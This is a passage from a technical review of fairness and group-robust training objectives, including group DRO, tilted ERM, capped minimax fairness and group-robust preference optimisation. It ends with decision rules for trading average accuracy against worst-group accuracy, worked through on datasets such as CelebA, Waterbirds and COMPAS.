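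*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares two authors with this benchmark, also found that constraints on HAM10000 narrowed the gap between age groups but lowered AUROC in both. Its ERM network had a gap of up to 13 points, compared with 4.1 for the benchmark's tuned ERM in 2026. If the two papers divide the ages similarly, better tuning may remove much of the gap without any fairness method. The 2025 paper proposes training a separate expert model for each group and using it only where it beats ERM on validation data. This ensures that no group does worse than under ERM on the validation set, but results may differ for new patients, and the system has to know each patient's group.

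*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) found smaller losses after bias mitigation. Performance stayed mostly stable but fell more on a set of brain-tumour scans. The mostly stable performance is weak evidence against levelling down, because the paper reports performance over all patients, which can hide a loss in one group.

### Adversarial training

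Adversarial training protects individual inputs instead of groups. An attacker can often make a network misclassify an image by changing its pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains the network on the result:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(\theta;(x+\delta,\,y))\Big]$$

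Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\epsilon$ is its largest permitted size. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is accuracy under attack.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured accuracy by class on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten equally common classes. They trained a ResNet-18 with and without adversarial training and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The table gives the two hardest and two easiest classes for the network trained without adversarial training.

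| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 → 65.2 | 0 → 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 → 73.1 | 0 → 33.6 |
| Ship | 96.5 → 93.6 | 0 → 59.2 |
| Car | 98.2 → 93.9 | 0 → 65.7 |

All four classes lost clean accuracy, but by very different amounts. Cats lost 23.5 points of clean accuracy and gained 17.3 points of robust accuracy, while cars lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 65.7 points of robust accuracy. Every class has the same number of images, so class size can't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues saw similar patterns with a larger network, another dataset and other kinds of robust training.

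These figures are for a small network in 2021 and are not a guide to how much adversarial training lowers accuracy today. In *WAT*, Li and Liu (2023) cite work that improved adversarial training with unlabelled data and wider networks.

Xu and colleagues explain the unequal effect with a model of two equally common classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. For example, in one dimension, the easy class might have mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The single threshold with the lowest average error is then −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. If an attacker can move any point by up to 1, the best defence is to set the threshold at 0.24, as if the means were −1 and 1. On unaltered data, this lowers the easy class's error to 1.3% but raises the hard class's to 18.9%. Average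 error rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%.

In this example the easy class gains clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 even cars and ships lost some. The model therefore helps explain why the loss is larger for hard classes, but not why easy classes lose accuracy too.

Giving the worst class more weight can help up to a point. Li and Liu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions under attack. Its robust accuracy was 46% on average and 23% on the worst class. They then varied that class's weight in the loss, dividing the remaining weight equally among the other nine classes.

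Raising the worst class's weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by 0.09%. The 23.1% is probably a relative change, like the measure Li and Liu propose for comparing methods. Part of the gain may only undo the harm of starting below 0.1, the weight each class would have under equal weighting. Raising the weight further, to 0.25, lowered both worst-class and average robust accuracy. This left each of the other classes with a weight of only 0.083, and one of them may have become the new worst class.

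### Why every group can lose at once

A limit of the model class can force one group to lose accuracy when another gains, but it can't explain why every group loses accuracy under fair training. The ERM network belongs to the same class and is more accurate for every group, so the fair network must lie below the Pareto frontier. The class may still contain no model that equalises the groups without such losses. Adversarial training is different because the ordinary network in the table has zero robust accuracy, so it isn't better on every measure. The loss of clean accuracy could therefore reflect a limit of the model class.

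Zietlow and colleagues blame generalisation. They divide each group's expected test error into label noise, bias (error from a model too simple to fit the data) and variance (error from fitting one particular training sample). A large network can fit all its training data, so bias is close to zero. If label noise is also negligible, the gap between groups $A$ and $B$ is approximately

$$|V_A - V_B|$$

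where $V$ is a group's variance term. A penalty that compares errors on the training data then has almost nothing to correct. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some penalties may merely add noise to training, which hurts everyone and happens to narrow the gap. They didn't test that mechanism directly.

The results with more varied data fit this explanation. In their CelebA experiments, RandAugment alone raised the lower of the two sexes' accuracies from 89.15% to 90.17%, while g-SMOTE alone raised it to 89.63%. RandAugment also improved results for both groups on all seven datasets in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues.

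The assumption of negligible label noise fails for chest X-rays. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that an automatic labeller had marked as "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Agreement was lowest for patients over 80, the age group for which the classifiers also did worst. This noise limits how much any method can help older patients, so it may explain why accuracy didn't improve, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell below that of ERM on the same labels.

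Reweighting can also hurt by reducing the effective amount of data. If example $i$ has weight $w_i$, a weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted one over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

examples, assuming equal noise. Balancing the four groups in Waterbirds cuts 4,795 images to an effective 650 or so, or 14%. Balancing the three ethnic groups in MIMIC-CXR leaves 73%, because they are less unequal in size. Reduced data can't explain the losses from the X-ray penalties in any case, since the penalised networks and balanced ERM sampled the groups in the same way.

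Training a separate classifier for each group leaves each one with less data. In the 2026 benchmark, this approach lowered accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 74.6%. Each classifier was trained on images with only one background, which included few birds of one type, so class imbalance probably contributed to the drop as well.

Poor tuning may explain some of the patient-record results. Pfohl and colleagues tuned the learning rate, network size and dropout (a form of regularisation) for ERM, then used the same values for DRO. Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO often needs much stronger regularisation than ERM, so these settings may have put DRO at a disadvantage. Poor tuning explains less of the 2026 benchmark's results, because that study tuned each method separately. Its careful tuning of ERM probably revealed levelling down that a weaker baseline would have hidden.

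Small losses are hard to establish in small groups. In the largest set of patient records, 24,638 patients were aged 18 to 30 and 0.69% of them died in hospital, so a test set of a quarter of the patients contains about 42 deaths in this group. The 95% interval for the group's AUROC ran from 0.64 to 0.80, so a substantial gain or loss could go undetected. In the 2026 benchmark, the same groups gained or lost on both validation and test data in only 49 of the 90 comparisons. Last-layer retraining improved both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two test sets, possibly because it had used some of the validation data for training.

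If the changes were due to chance alone, both groups should gain about as often as both lose. Excluding RandAugment, both gained in 22 comparisons and both lost in 39. The imbalance suggests real harm, but the comparisons aren't independent. All the methods share the same seven ERM baselines, so one baseline that scored high by chance would make every method look worse on that dataset.

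## Training objectives that set the balance between average and worst group

Several training objectives let a developer choose a balance between ERM and group DRO by setting a weight, a tilt, a quantile or a cap. Each of these fails under different conditions.

The two noisy groups from the discussion of excess risk show how the objectives differ. The model makes the same prediction $\theta$ for everyone. Group A has a loss of $\theta^2+4$, group B has a loss of $(\theta-1)^2$, and the groups are equally common. ERM gives $\theta = 0.5$ and group DRO gives $\theta = 0$.

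### Blending the two losses

The simplest objective mixes the average and worst-group losses, with a weight $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\chi)\,L_{\text{average}} + \chi\,\max_g L_g$$

In the example, the slope of this loss is $2\theta-(1-\chi)$, so the minimum is at $\theta = (1-\chi)/2$. The average loss there is $2.25+\chi^2/4$ and the worst-group loss is $4+(1-\chi)^2/4$. Setting $\chi = 0.5$ achieves three quarters of the reduction in worst-group loss that $\chi = 1$ would, with a quarter of the increase in average loss. The first steps away from ERM raise the average loss only slightly because it is nearly flat around its minimum.

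Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, propose this blend for language models and show that it equals

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_g \big((1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi\alpha_g\big)L_g$$

Here the $\mu_g$ are fixed group weights, and the $\alpha_g$ are weights that add up to one and shift to whichever group has the highest loss. No group's total weight can fall below $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. If the fixed weights are each group's share of the Waterbirds training set and $\chi$ is 0.5, landbirds on land keep at least 36% of the weight, whereas group DRO could reduce their weight almost to zero.

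A related objective lets the developer set the radius $\rho$ of a ball of group weights centred on equal weighting. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, use an earlier result that the worst weighting in this ball gives

$$\text{mean}(L_g)+\sqrt{\rho\,\text{Var}(L_g)}$$

with the mean and variance taken across groups. (They apply it separately within each class.) For two equally common groups and $\rho$ up to 1, this is the blended loss with $\chi = \sqrt{\rho}$. Beyond 1, the ball includes negative weights, so the objective can reward a model for doing worse on the better-off group. In the example, $\rho = 4$ gives $\theta = -0.5$ and losses of 4.25 and 2.25. Both groups are then worse off than under group DRO, where their losses are 4 and 1, although the gap between them is narrower.

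Blending also fails when the frontier between the extremes is not convex. Suppose training can produce only three models:

| Model | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3% | 40% |
| Compromise | 5.5% | 28% |
| Group DRO | 7% | 10% |

All three models are on the Pareto frontier because none beats another on both measures, but no value of $\chi$ selects the compromise model. The ERM model has the lowest blended error when $\chi$ is below 0.118, and the group DRO model has the lowest when it is above. A developer who raised $\chi$ in small steps would see the selected model switch directly from ERM to group DRO.

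### Tilting the average

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average with a smooth function that approaches the maximum as a setting $t$, the tilt, increases. Applied to groups with shares $p_g$, it is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\sum_g p_g\,e^{tL_g}\Big)$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the average loss, and as $t$ goes to infinity, it becomes the worst-group loss. At each training step, a group's weight is proportional to $p_g e^{tL_g}$, so every group keeps some weight but groups with high losses get more. In the two-group example, setting $t$ to 0.1, 0.5 and 1 gives $\theta$ = 0.41, 0.16 and 0.04, respectively.

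The same formula works for individual examples instead of groups. For a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove that raising $t$ never increases the largest loss and never decreases the average loss. They also point out that tilting can change the slope of a linear classifier's boundary, while changing the decision threshold after training only shifts the boundary.

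A negative tilt reduces the weight of examples with high losses. A developer can therefore use a positive tilt across groups and a negative one across examples within each group, which protects rare groups while discounting likely labelling errors. Li and colleagues tested this on HIV-1, a biological dataset with two classes, after cutting the rare class to one example for every 20 of the common class and shuffling 30% of the labels. Accuracy on the rare class was 24.0% with ERM and 77.8% with the combined tilts, while accuracy on all test examples was 83.1% with ERM and 90.0% with the combined tilts.

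The right tilt is hard to guess because it depends on the scale of the losses. Multiplying every loss by ten has the same effect on the solution as multiplying $t$ by ten. The effect of a tilt also depends on noise that no model can remove. At a tilt of 0.1, raising group A's unavoidable loss from 4 to 40 would move $\theta$ from 0.41 to 0.02, which is almost the group DRO solution. The same change would not affect $\theta$ under the blended loss. On clean HIV-1 data, Li and colleagues used a class-level tilt of 0.1 when the class ratio was 1 to 4, and 50 when it was 1 to 20.

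The value of the objective is also hard to interpret. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) studies how well the tilted training loss estimates a model's average loss on new data, and notes that the tilted loss increases with $t$. When $t$ is positive, the tilted loss can therefore be well above the average loss even on the training data.

### Minimising a quantile

A developer may be willing to ignore the very worst cases. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) assumes that a model will meet environments, such as new hospitals, drawn at random from some distribution, and proposes training it to perform well with probability $\alpha$ instead of in every possible environment. The objective is the $\alpha$-quantile of the loss across environments, the level the loss stays at or below with probability $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.9$,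 how high the loss rises in the worst tenth of environments does not affect the objective.

Unlike CVaR, the mean loss of the worst fraction of examples, a quantile doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are. In the earlier training set, 940 ordinary examples have a loss of 0.1, 50 rare examples have a loss of 1, and 10 mislabelled examples have a loss of 5. The 97% quantile is 1, the loss of the rare group, and the mislabelled examples don't affect it. The 90% quantile is 0.1, so the rare group doesn't affect it either. The 99.5% quantile is 5 and depends only on the mislabelled examples. A quantile protects the rare group here only if the developer sets its level $\alpha$ between 94% and 99%.

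The quantile is a poor fit for a handful of named groups. If four groups count equally, $\alpha = 0.75$ allows the model to fail completely on one of them, which group DRO is designed to prevent. Quantiles make more sense when there are many environments and the developer cares about future ones. They are hard to optimise, though, because the loss at a given rank changes abruptly when a different example or environment takes that rank. Li and colleagues offer tilting as a smooth approximation.

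### Capping the worst group's error

Instead of choosing an abstract weight, a developer can state the highest acceptable error. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, minimise the average loss while keeping every group's loss at or below a cap $\gamma$:

$$\min_h\; L_{\text{average}}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_g(h)\le\gamma\ \text{ for every group } g$$

A cap on the worst group's loss becomes a floor when the measure is accuracy. In the two-group example, a loss cap of 4.1 gives $\theta = 0.32$ and an average loss of 2.28, only 0.03 above ERM's. No model can meet a cap below 4.

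The algorithm keeps a penalty $\lambda_g$ for each group:

1. Set every penalty to zero.
2. Train a model that minimises $\sum_g (p_g+\lambda_g)L_g$.
3. Raise the penalty of every group whose loss is above the cap, and lower the others, but never below zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. For each new input, pick one of the trained models at random and use its prediction.

Choosing randomly between models can reach trade-offs that blending cannot. In the table of three models, using the group DRO model 40% of the time and the ERM model otherwise gives a worst-group error of 28% and an average error of 4.6%. The compromise model has the same worst-group error but an average error of 5.5%. However, with random choice, two people with identical records may get different predictions, which could be unacceptable in lending or medicine.

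To choose a cap, Diana and colleagues find the lowest worst-group error that any model in the class can reach and the worst-group error of the model with the lowest average error. They then run the algorithm for several caps between the two and plot the results. On COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, they capped the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model predicted would reoffend. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. A cap of 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and a cap of zero gave 44%, which a model can achieve by predicting that nobody will reoffend. These figures are for the training data, so errors for new defendants may be higher.

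The guarantee requires an exact solution to the weighted problem in step 2. Linear regression has one, but for classification error Diana and colleagues use a substitute loss and call the algorithm "a principled heuristic". The guarantee can also require many rounds. With four groups and a tolerance of 0.05, their formulas give 277 rounds for finding the lowest worst-group loss but about 17 million for solving the capped problem. These are worst-case figures, but each round requires training a complete model.

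A cap on training error may not hold for new data. Diana and colleagues bound the gap between training and test error for each group by a quantity that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so the smallest group is the most likely to exceed its cap. Training and test errors were nearly identical in a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, where each group had a few thousand examples. The bound would guarantee very little for the group of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, which has 56 training examples.

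### Breaking ties in favour of the other groups

Minimising the worst group's loss can leave the other groups' losses undetermined. Suppose the model in the two-group example can make a separate prediction for each group, $a$ for group A and $b$ for group B. The worst-group loss is lowest at $a = 0$, where it is 4. Any $b$ from −1 to 3 keeps group B's loss at or below 4, so the group DRO objective is the same for all of these values, even though group B's loss is zero at $b = 1$. Once all the weight is on group A, training no longer improves predictions for group B.

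*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) removes this indifference by choosing, from the classifiers on the Pareto frontier, the one with the smallest maximum group loss. The frontier is defined by the losses of all the groups, so a classifier is on it only if no other classifier lowers one group's loss without raising another's. The paper calls this property "no unnecessary harm". In the example, it requires $b = 1$.

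When $\gamma$ is set to the lowest achievable worst-group loss, the capped objective also breaks ties between models that reach it by choosing the one with the lowest average loss. A developer who finds the average accuracy too low can raise the cap, but the minimax Pareto rule has no setting to adjust.

Both approaches avoid the levelling down that equality constraints can cause. On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex, Diana and colleagues found a model with an error of about 32.5% on the worst group and 29.5% on the best. A method that required equal errors raised every group's error to between 38% and 39%.

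### Zero training loss and missing group labels

As with group DRO, none of these settings matters once a network fits all its training data, so a developer needs strong regularisation, early stopping, or group weights adjusted using losses on held-out data.

All the group objectives also require a group label for every training example. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) addresses data in which only some examples have these labels. Its method trains against the highest-loss assignment of the unlabelled examples to groups, among all assignments that keep each group's share within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of its estimated value. If the true assignment is among the allowed ones, the objective is never lower than the true group DRO loss, so a low value guarantees that the worst group's training loss is low.

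The tolerance is hard to set for a small group. If the true shares are known, Lokhande and colleagues' bound guarantees that the true assignment is allowed with probability at least $1-2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. For the 4,795 images of Waterbirds, a tolerance of two percentage points ($\epsilon = 0.02$) makes this lower bound about 96%. But waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the images, so the method could assign them nearly three times their true share, or only the examples already labelled. The worst assignment also tends to put high-loss examples in the groups with the most weight, so the method is vulnerable to mislabelled examples, as CVaR is.

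### Controllable prompt tuning

The controllable prompt tuning of Phan and colleagues uses a vector $c$ with one number per group. Training aims to make each group's loss inversely proportional to its number, so doubling a group's number asks for half the loss relative to the others. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute every group's loss and multiply it by the group's number in $c$.
2. Find the direction of change in the model that would make these scaled losses most equal.
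3. Choose group weights whose combined gradient step is as close as possible to that direction, without raising the largest scaled loss and with a limit on how much the others may rise.
4. Update the model. Once the scaled losses are nearly equal, use equal weights instead.

The method accounts for all the groups at every step, but its target is still equal scaled losses. Like group DRO, it therefore has difficulty when groups differ in noise, and step 3 can let performance drop on a group where the model already does well.

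A developer who wants several settings of $c$ would normally have to train and store a network for each. Phan and colleagues avoid storing them all by freezing a pretrained vision transformer (ViT) and training only prompts, which are short sequences of extra inputs to its layers. Each setting still needs its own training run, but for Waterbirds and CelebA this means training 94,000 parameters, compared with 23 million in a ResNet-50.

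The table shows the percentage average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, followed by the percentage worst-group accuracy. "Balanced" means the new method with every number in $c$ equal to one.

| Network | Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ERM | 97.1 / 70.0 | 94.8 / 45.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Group DRO | 93.2 / 86.7 | 92.9 / 86.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Balanced | 90.9 / 91.9 | 92.7 / 91.4 |
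| ViT with prompts | ERM | 97.5 / 64.4 | 95.6 / 58.3 |
| ViT with prompts | Balanced | 96.3 / 93.5 | 93.2 / 92.0 |

The balanced ResNet-50 result on Waterbirds contains an error, because the reported average is lower than the worst-group accuracy, which is impossible. If the two figures were swapped, the average is 91.9%, still below group DRO's. The full method's high Waterbirds average therefore seems to come more from the transformer and its pretraining than from the new objective. On CelebA, the ResNet-50 model's worst-group accuracy is 5.1 points higher than group DRO's, and its average is nearly the same. However, the group DRO results in that comparison come from earlier papers. Seo and Han's group DRO model reached 88.4% on the worst group, which would reduce the gain to 3.0 points.

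A fairer comparison uses the same network throughout. With a large CLIP model (a network pretrained on images and their captions) and 12,288 trainable parameters on Waterbirds, Phan and colleagues report:

| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| Group DRO | 95.8% | 90.5% |
| New method, all groups equal | 95.6% | 91.9% |
| New method, larger numbers for the majority groups | 97.0% | 90.2% |

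The last setting is the most attractive of the four for many uses. Compared with ERM, its average accuracy is 0.4 points lower and its worst-group accuracy is 5.9 points higher. Compared with group DRO, its average accuracy is 1.2 points higher and its worst-group accuracy is 0.3 points lower.

Changing $c$ in the other direction can lower both average and worst-group accuracy. After one epoch on CelebA, doubling the number for blond men raised their accuracy from 91.7% to 95.6%. But accuracy on dark-haired men fell from 93.4% to 91.1%, making them the new worst group, and average accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.9%. The unweighted mean over groups rose from 92.7% to 93.0%. The oversized group correction in the Waterbirds experiments of Sagawa and colleagues failed for the same reason.

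### Raising both accuracies

With any of these objectives, training can only produce models that the data and network make possible. Collecting more data from a rare group can make better models possible. The clean HIV-1 results of Li and colleagues let us compare reweighting a small number of rare examples with having about five times as many. The test set appears to have kept the original ratio of 1 to 4, because with a ratio of 1 to 20 some of the paper's classifiers would be implausibly bad on the common class. Assuming it did, the last column here shows the average accuracy calculated for a population with a ratio of 1 to 20.

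| Training data | Training | Rare class | Average, 1:4 | Average, 1:20 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | ERM | 50.3% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| 1:20 | Tilted | 83.6% | 92.1% | 93.7% |
| 1:4 | ERM | 82.2% | 93.4% | 95.5% |

Tilting and extra data helped the rare class about equally. Both also raised the average on the test set, as robust methods do on the rebalanced Waterbirds test set. In a population where the rare class is in fact rare, the extra data lowered the average by about 0.6 points and tilting lowered it by 2.4. Some of the 0.6-point drop is probably because ERM predicts the rare class more often after training on more examples of it. Giving the extra examples less weight would correct for that, but would also reduce the gain on the rare class.

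Better features can also raise both accuracies, but only if the training objective uses them. In Phan and colleagues' first results table, replacing the ResNet-50 with the transformer under balanced training raised average accuracy on Waterbirds by at least 4.4 points and worst-group accuracy by at least 1.6. Under ERM, the same change raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.6. The last-layer retraining experiments showed the same pattern.

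Developers can also average the weights of several trained networks. Phan and colleagues cite "model soups" (Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), which average the weights of fine-tuned models, as a means of learning richer features and relying less on spurious ones. If the losses are convex, averaging two models gives a loss on every group that is at most the mean of their losses, which is the expected loss from choosing between them at random with equal odds. In the two-group example, averaging the ERM and group DRO solutions gives $\theta = 0.25$, with losses of 4.06 and 0.56, compared with expected losses of 4.13 and 0.63 from a coin toss. Neural networks have no such guarantee, because two good networks may have a region of high loss between them, so a developer has to test the averaged network on each group.

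### Choosing the data mix for language models

Language models learn from mixtures of sources and topics, and group DRO can treat each source or topic as a group. *DoReMi* (2023) does this in two stages. As Ramesh and colleagues describe it, developers first train a small model to find how much weight each topic needs, then train a larger model with those weights. The larger model therefore trains on a fixed data mix with an unchanged objective.

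This approach relies on the link that Słowik and Bottou proved between DRO and rebalanced data, and it assumes that the right balance for a small model also suits a large one. That assumption can fail because a topic may have a high loss in the small model when it needs more capacity, and the large model may learn it easily without the extra weight. The weights also depend on how the developer divides the data into topics, because merging a difficult topic with an easy one hides the difficult topic's loss.

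### Group Robust Preference Optimization

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a language model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs without first training a separate reward model. Let $h$ be the difference in log-probabilities that measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the preferred response than a fixed reference model does. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. A variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead uses $(h-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, which penalises very large values of $h$.

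Both normally average the loss over all pairs, so the largest groups of people have the most influence. Group Robust Preference Optimization minimises the highest group loss instead. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.) The prompt includes the asker's group, so the model can give different groups different answers. The algorithm is close to that of Sagawa and colleagues, but it samples groups in proportion to their size and scales up the losses of small groups to compensate.

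Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic preferences from two groups. When the groups differed only in size, it did slightly better than weighting each group by the inverse of its size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weighting had no effect, while the robust method reduced the worst-group loss. But in one set of experiments, robust IPO chose responses with lower true reward for the worst group than ordinary IPO did, despite having a lower worst-group loss. The researchers attribute this to overfitting.

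They then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model from 2024, on survey answers from five countries: Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The most popular answer in a country counted as the preferred response and a randomly chosen alternative as the rejected one. Averaged over five runs, robust IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst country than ordinary IPO, and a smaller gap between the best and worst countries. The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries that did worst before preference training began. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order listed, these were Egypt and Japan, two of the three with the most data, so a lack of data wouldn't explain their low accuracy.

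The experiment gives little evidence about the trade-off, because Ramesh and colleagues compare the methods by worst-country results and don't report average accuracy across countries. They acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and could lower average performance. They propose the blended loss for that reason, but they don't test it and leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. The test sets are also small, at a tenth of the data or about 30 to 70 questions per country, so the sampling error on a country's accuracy is around six points or more. Because the most popular answer always counts as correct, the method protects countries that the model serves badly but not people who hold minority views within a country.

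Developers can also build the balance into the reward. According to Ramesh and colleagues, one earlier approach trains a single reward model with a fixed weight between helpfulness and harmlessness data, while *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a separate reward function for each subpopulation and trains the language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' rewards. This requires the rewards to be on comparable scales. If one group's reward function consistently gives lower scores, that group always appears worst off, and training concentrates on it even if its members are satisfied. Regret objectives, such as the 2026 method for training language models on human preferences, partly avoid this problem.

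## How to decide which loss of average accuracy is worth accepting

A training objective with an adjustable weight, tilt or cap can produce many models, and someone has to choose which one to deploy. In the simplest case, an engineer chooses between two trained networks, one with higher average accuracy and the other with higher worst-group accuracy. The right choice depends on which inputs the network will receive, how much harm each error does, and whether errors on some people should count more than errors on others.

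### The break-even share

On CelebA, ERM had an average accuracy of 94.8% and classified 41.1% of blond men correctly, while early-stopped group DRO had an average accuracy of 91.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 88.3%. *ExMap* counts 180 blond men among the 19,962 test images, or 0.90%. We assume for now that blond men are also group DRO's worst group.

Let $p$ be the worst group's share of the test data, $d$ the points of average accuracy lost, and $b$ the points that the worst group gains. The other groups together then lose $(d+pb)/(1-p)$ points, or 3.46 here. Now suppose the worst group makes up a share $w$ of the inputs in deployment, while the other groups keep their proportions to one another. The two networks are equally accurate overall when $wb$ equals $(1-w)$ times the other groups' loss, which gives

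$$w^* = \frac{d+pb}{d+b}$$

With $d = 3.0$, $b = 47.2$ and $p = 0.0090$, the break-even share is 6.8%. Using the training share of 0.85% for $p$ gives the same figure. Group DRO therefore has higher overall accuracy only if blond men are more than about 7.6 times as common in deployment as in the test set.

Errors may not all cost the same. If an error on a blond man costs $k$ times as much as any other error, the break-even share becomes

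$$w^* = \frac{d+pb}{d+pb+k(1-p)b}$$

The break-even share of blond men falls to 1.4% at $k = 5$ and to about 0.9% at $k = 8$. Blond men make up about 0.9% of the CelebA test set, so at that mix group DRO is the better choice only for someone who would accept eight errors on other people to prevent one on a blond man.

The 6.8% figure is imprecise. The test set has only 180 blond men, so sampling error alone puts the break-even share anywhere from about 5.4% to 8.2%. If blond men were not group DRO's worst group, their accuracy was above 88.3% and the share is lower, though never below 5.7%. For Seo and Han's networks, where group DRO lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 53.9, the share is 5.0%.

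The assumption about the other groups matters more. In Yang and colleagues' results, group DRO correctly labelled about 130 more blond people than ERM but mislabelled about 870 more dark-haired ones. If blond people became more common while keeping their present ratio of about 14 women to one man, group DRO would have the higher overall accuracy only once they made up about half of all images, compared with 13% now.

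### Rules for an uncertain mix

Engineers seldom know the future mix of groups exactly. Suppose an engineer expects blond men to make up between 0.5% and 10% of the images and considers every share in that range equally likely. Let $A_q(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ under mix $q$, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of mixes the engineer considers possible. The table shows the results of applying five rules to the two CelebA networks, treating everyone except blond men as one group.

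| Rule | Quantity to maximise | What the engineer must supply | Choice here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | $\mathbb{E}_q[A_q(f)]$ | A forecast of the mix | ERM |
| Maximin | $\min_{q\in\mathcal{M}} A_q(f)$ | The possible mixes | Group DRO |
| Hurwicz's rule | $\alpha\max_{q\in\mathcal{M}} A_q(f)+(1-\alpha)\min_{q\in\mathcal{M}} A_q(f)$ | The possible mixes and a degree of optimism $\alpha$ | ERM if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.33 |
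| Minimax regret | $-\max_{q\in\mathcal{M}}\big[\max_{f'}A_q(f')-A_q(f)\big]$ | The possible mixes and all the available models | ERM |
| Priority to the worse-off | $\mathbb{E}_q\big[\sum_g q_g\,\phi(a_g(f))\big]$ | A forecast and a curve $\phi$ that flattens as accuracy rises | Group DRO if $\phi$ is the logarithm |

Choosing by expected accuracy is an application of expected utility theory, whose standard source is Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (2nd ed., 1972; first published 1954). Accuracy is a weighted sum of the group shares, so the choice depends only on the mean forecast. Here the mean is 5.25%, below the break-even share of 6.8%. An engineer who is very unsure of the mix can still choose ERM if they are confident that its mean is below 6.8%.

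Maximin goes back to Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Here the choice depends only on the 10% limit, where ERM would be right on 89.9% of images and group DRO on 91.5%. Lowering the limit to 6% would reverse the choice, no matter how unlikely shares between 6% and 10% are. If every mix is possible, the worst one consists of a single group, so maximin means choosing by worst-group accuracy. Using that criterion to handle uncertainty means preparing for a deployment in which every image shows a blond man. A less extreme version makes sense when a system becomes useless or dangerous below some overall accuracy, because the worst plausible mix then matters more than the typical one.

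In February 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that mixes the best case with the worst, in a discussion paper for the Cowles Commission. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts that he meant it for cases where the evidence is too sparse to assign any probabilities. The blended training loss of Ramesh and colleagues is similar but mixes the average with the worst case. Computing that average requires group weights, which Hurwicz assumed were unavailable.

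The post also gives a simplified proof of a theorem by Hurwicz about choosing between options without probabilities. The theorem assumes that preferences are consistent, that an option which does better in every case is never ranked lower, that it doesn't matter which case brings which result, and that merging two cases changes nothing if each option gives the same result in both. Any rule that meets these conditions can depend only on the best and worst results. If the cases are groups, a model that raised a middling group's accuracy from 70% to 85%, with the best and worst accuracies unchanged, would get no credit. Requiring credit for such an improvement contradicts the other conditions.

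An engineer can avoid this result by rejecting the condition that it doesn't matter which group gets which accuracy, since some groups are more common than others. They could also weight all groups equally, as unbiased accuracy does. But splitting blond men into two age groups would then raise their combined weight from a quarter to two fifths, even if the network did equally well on both.

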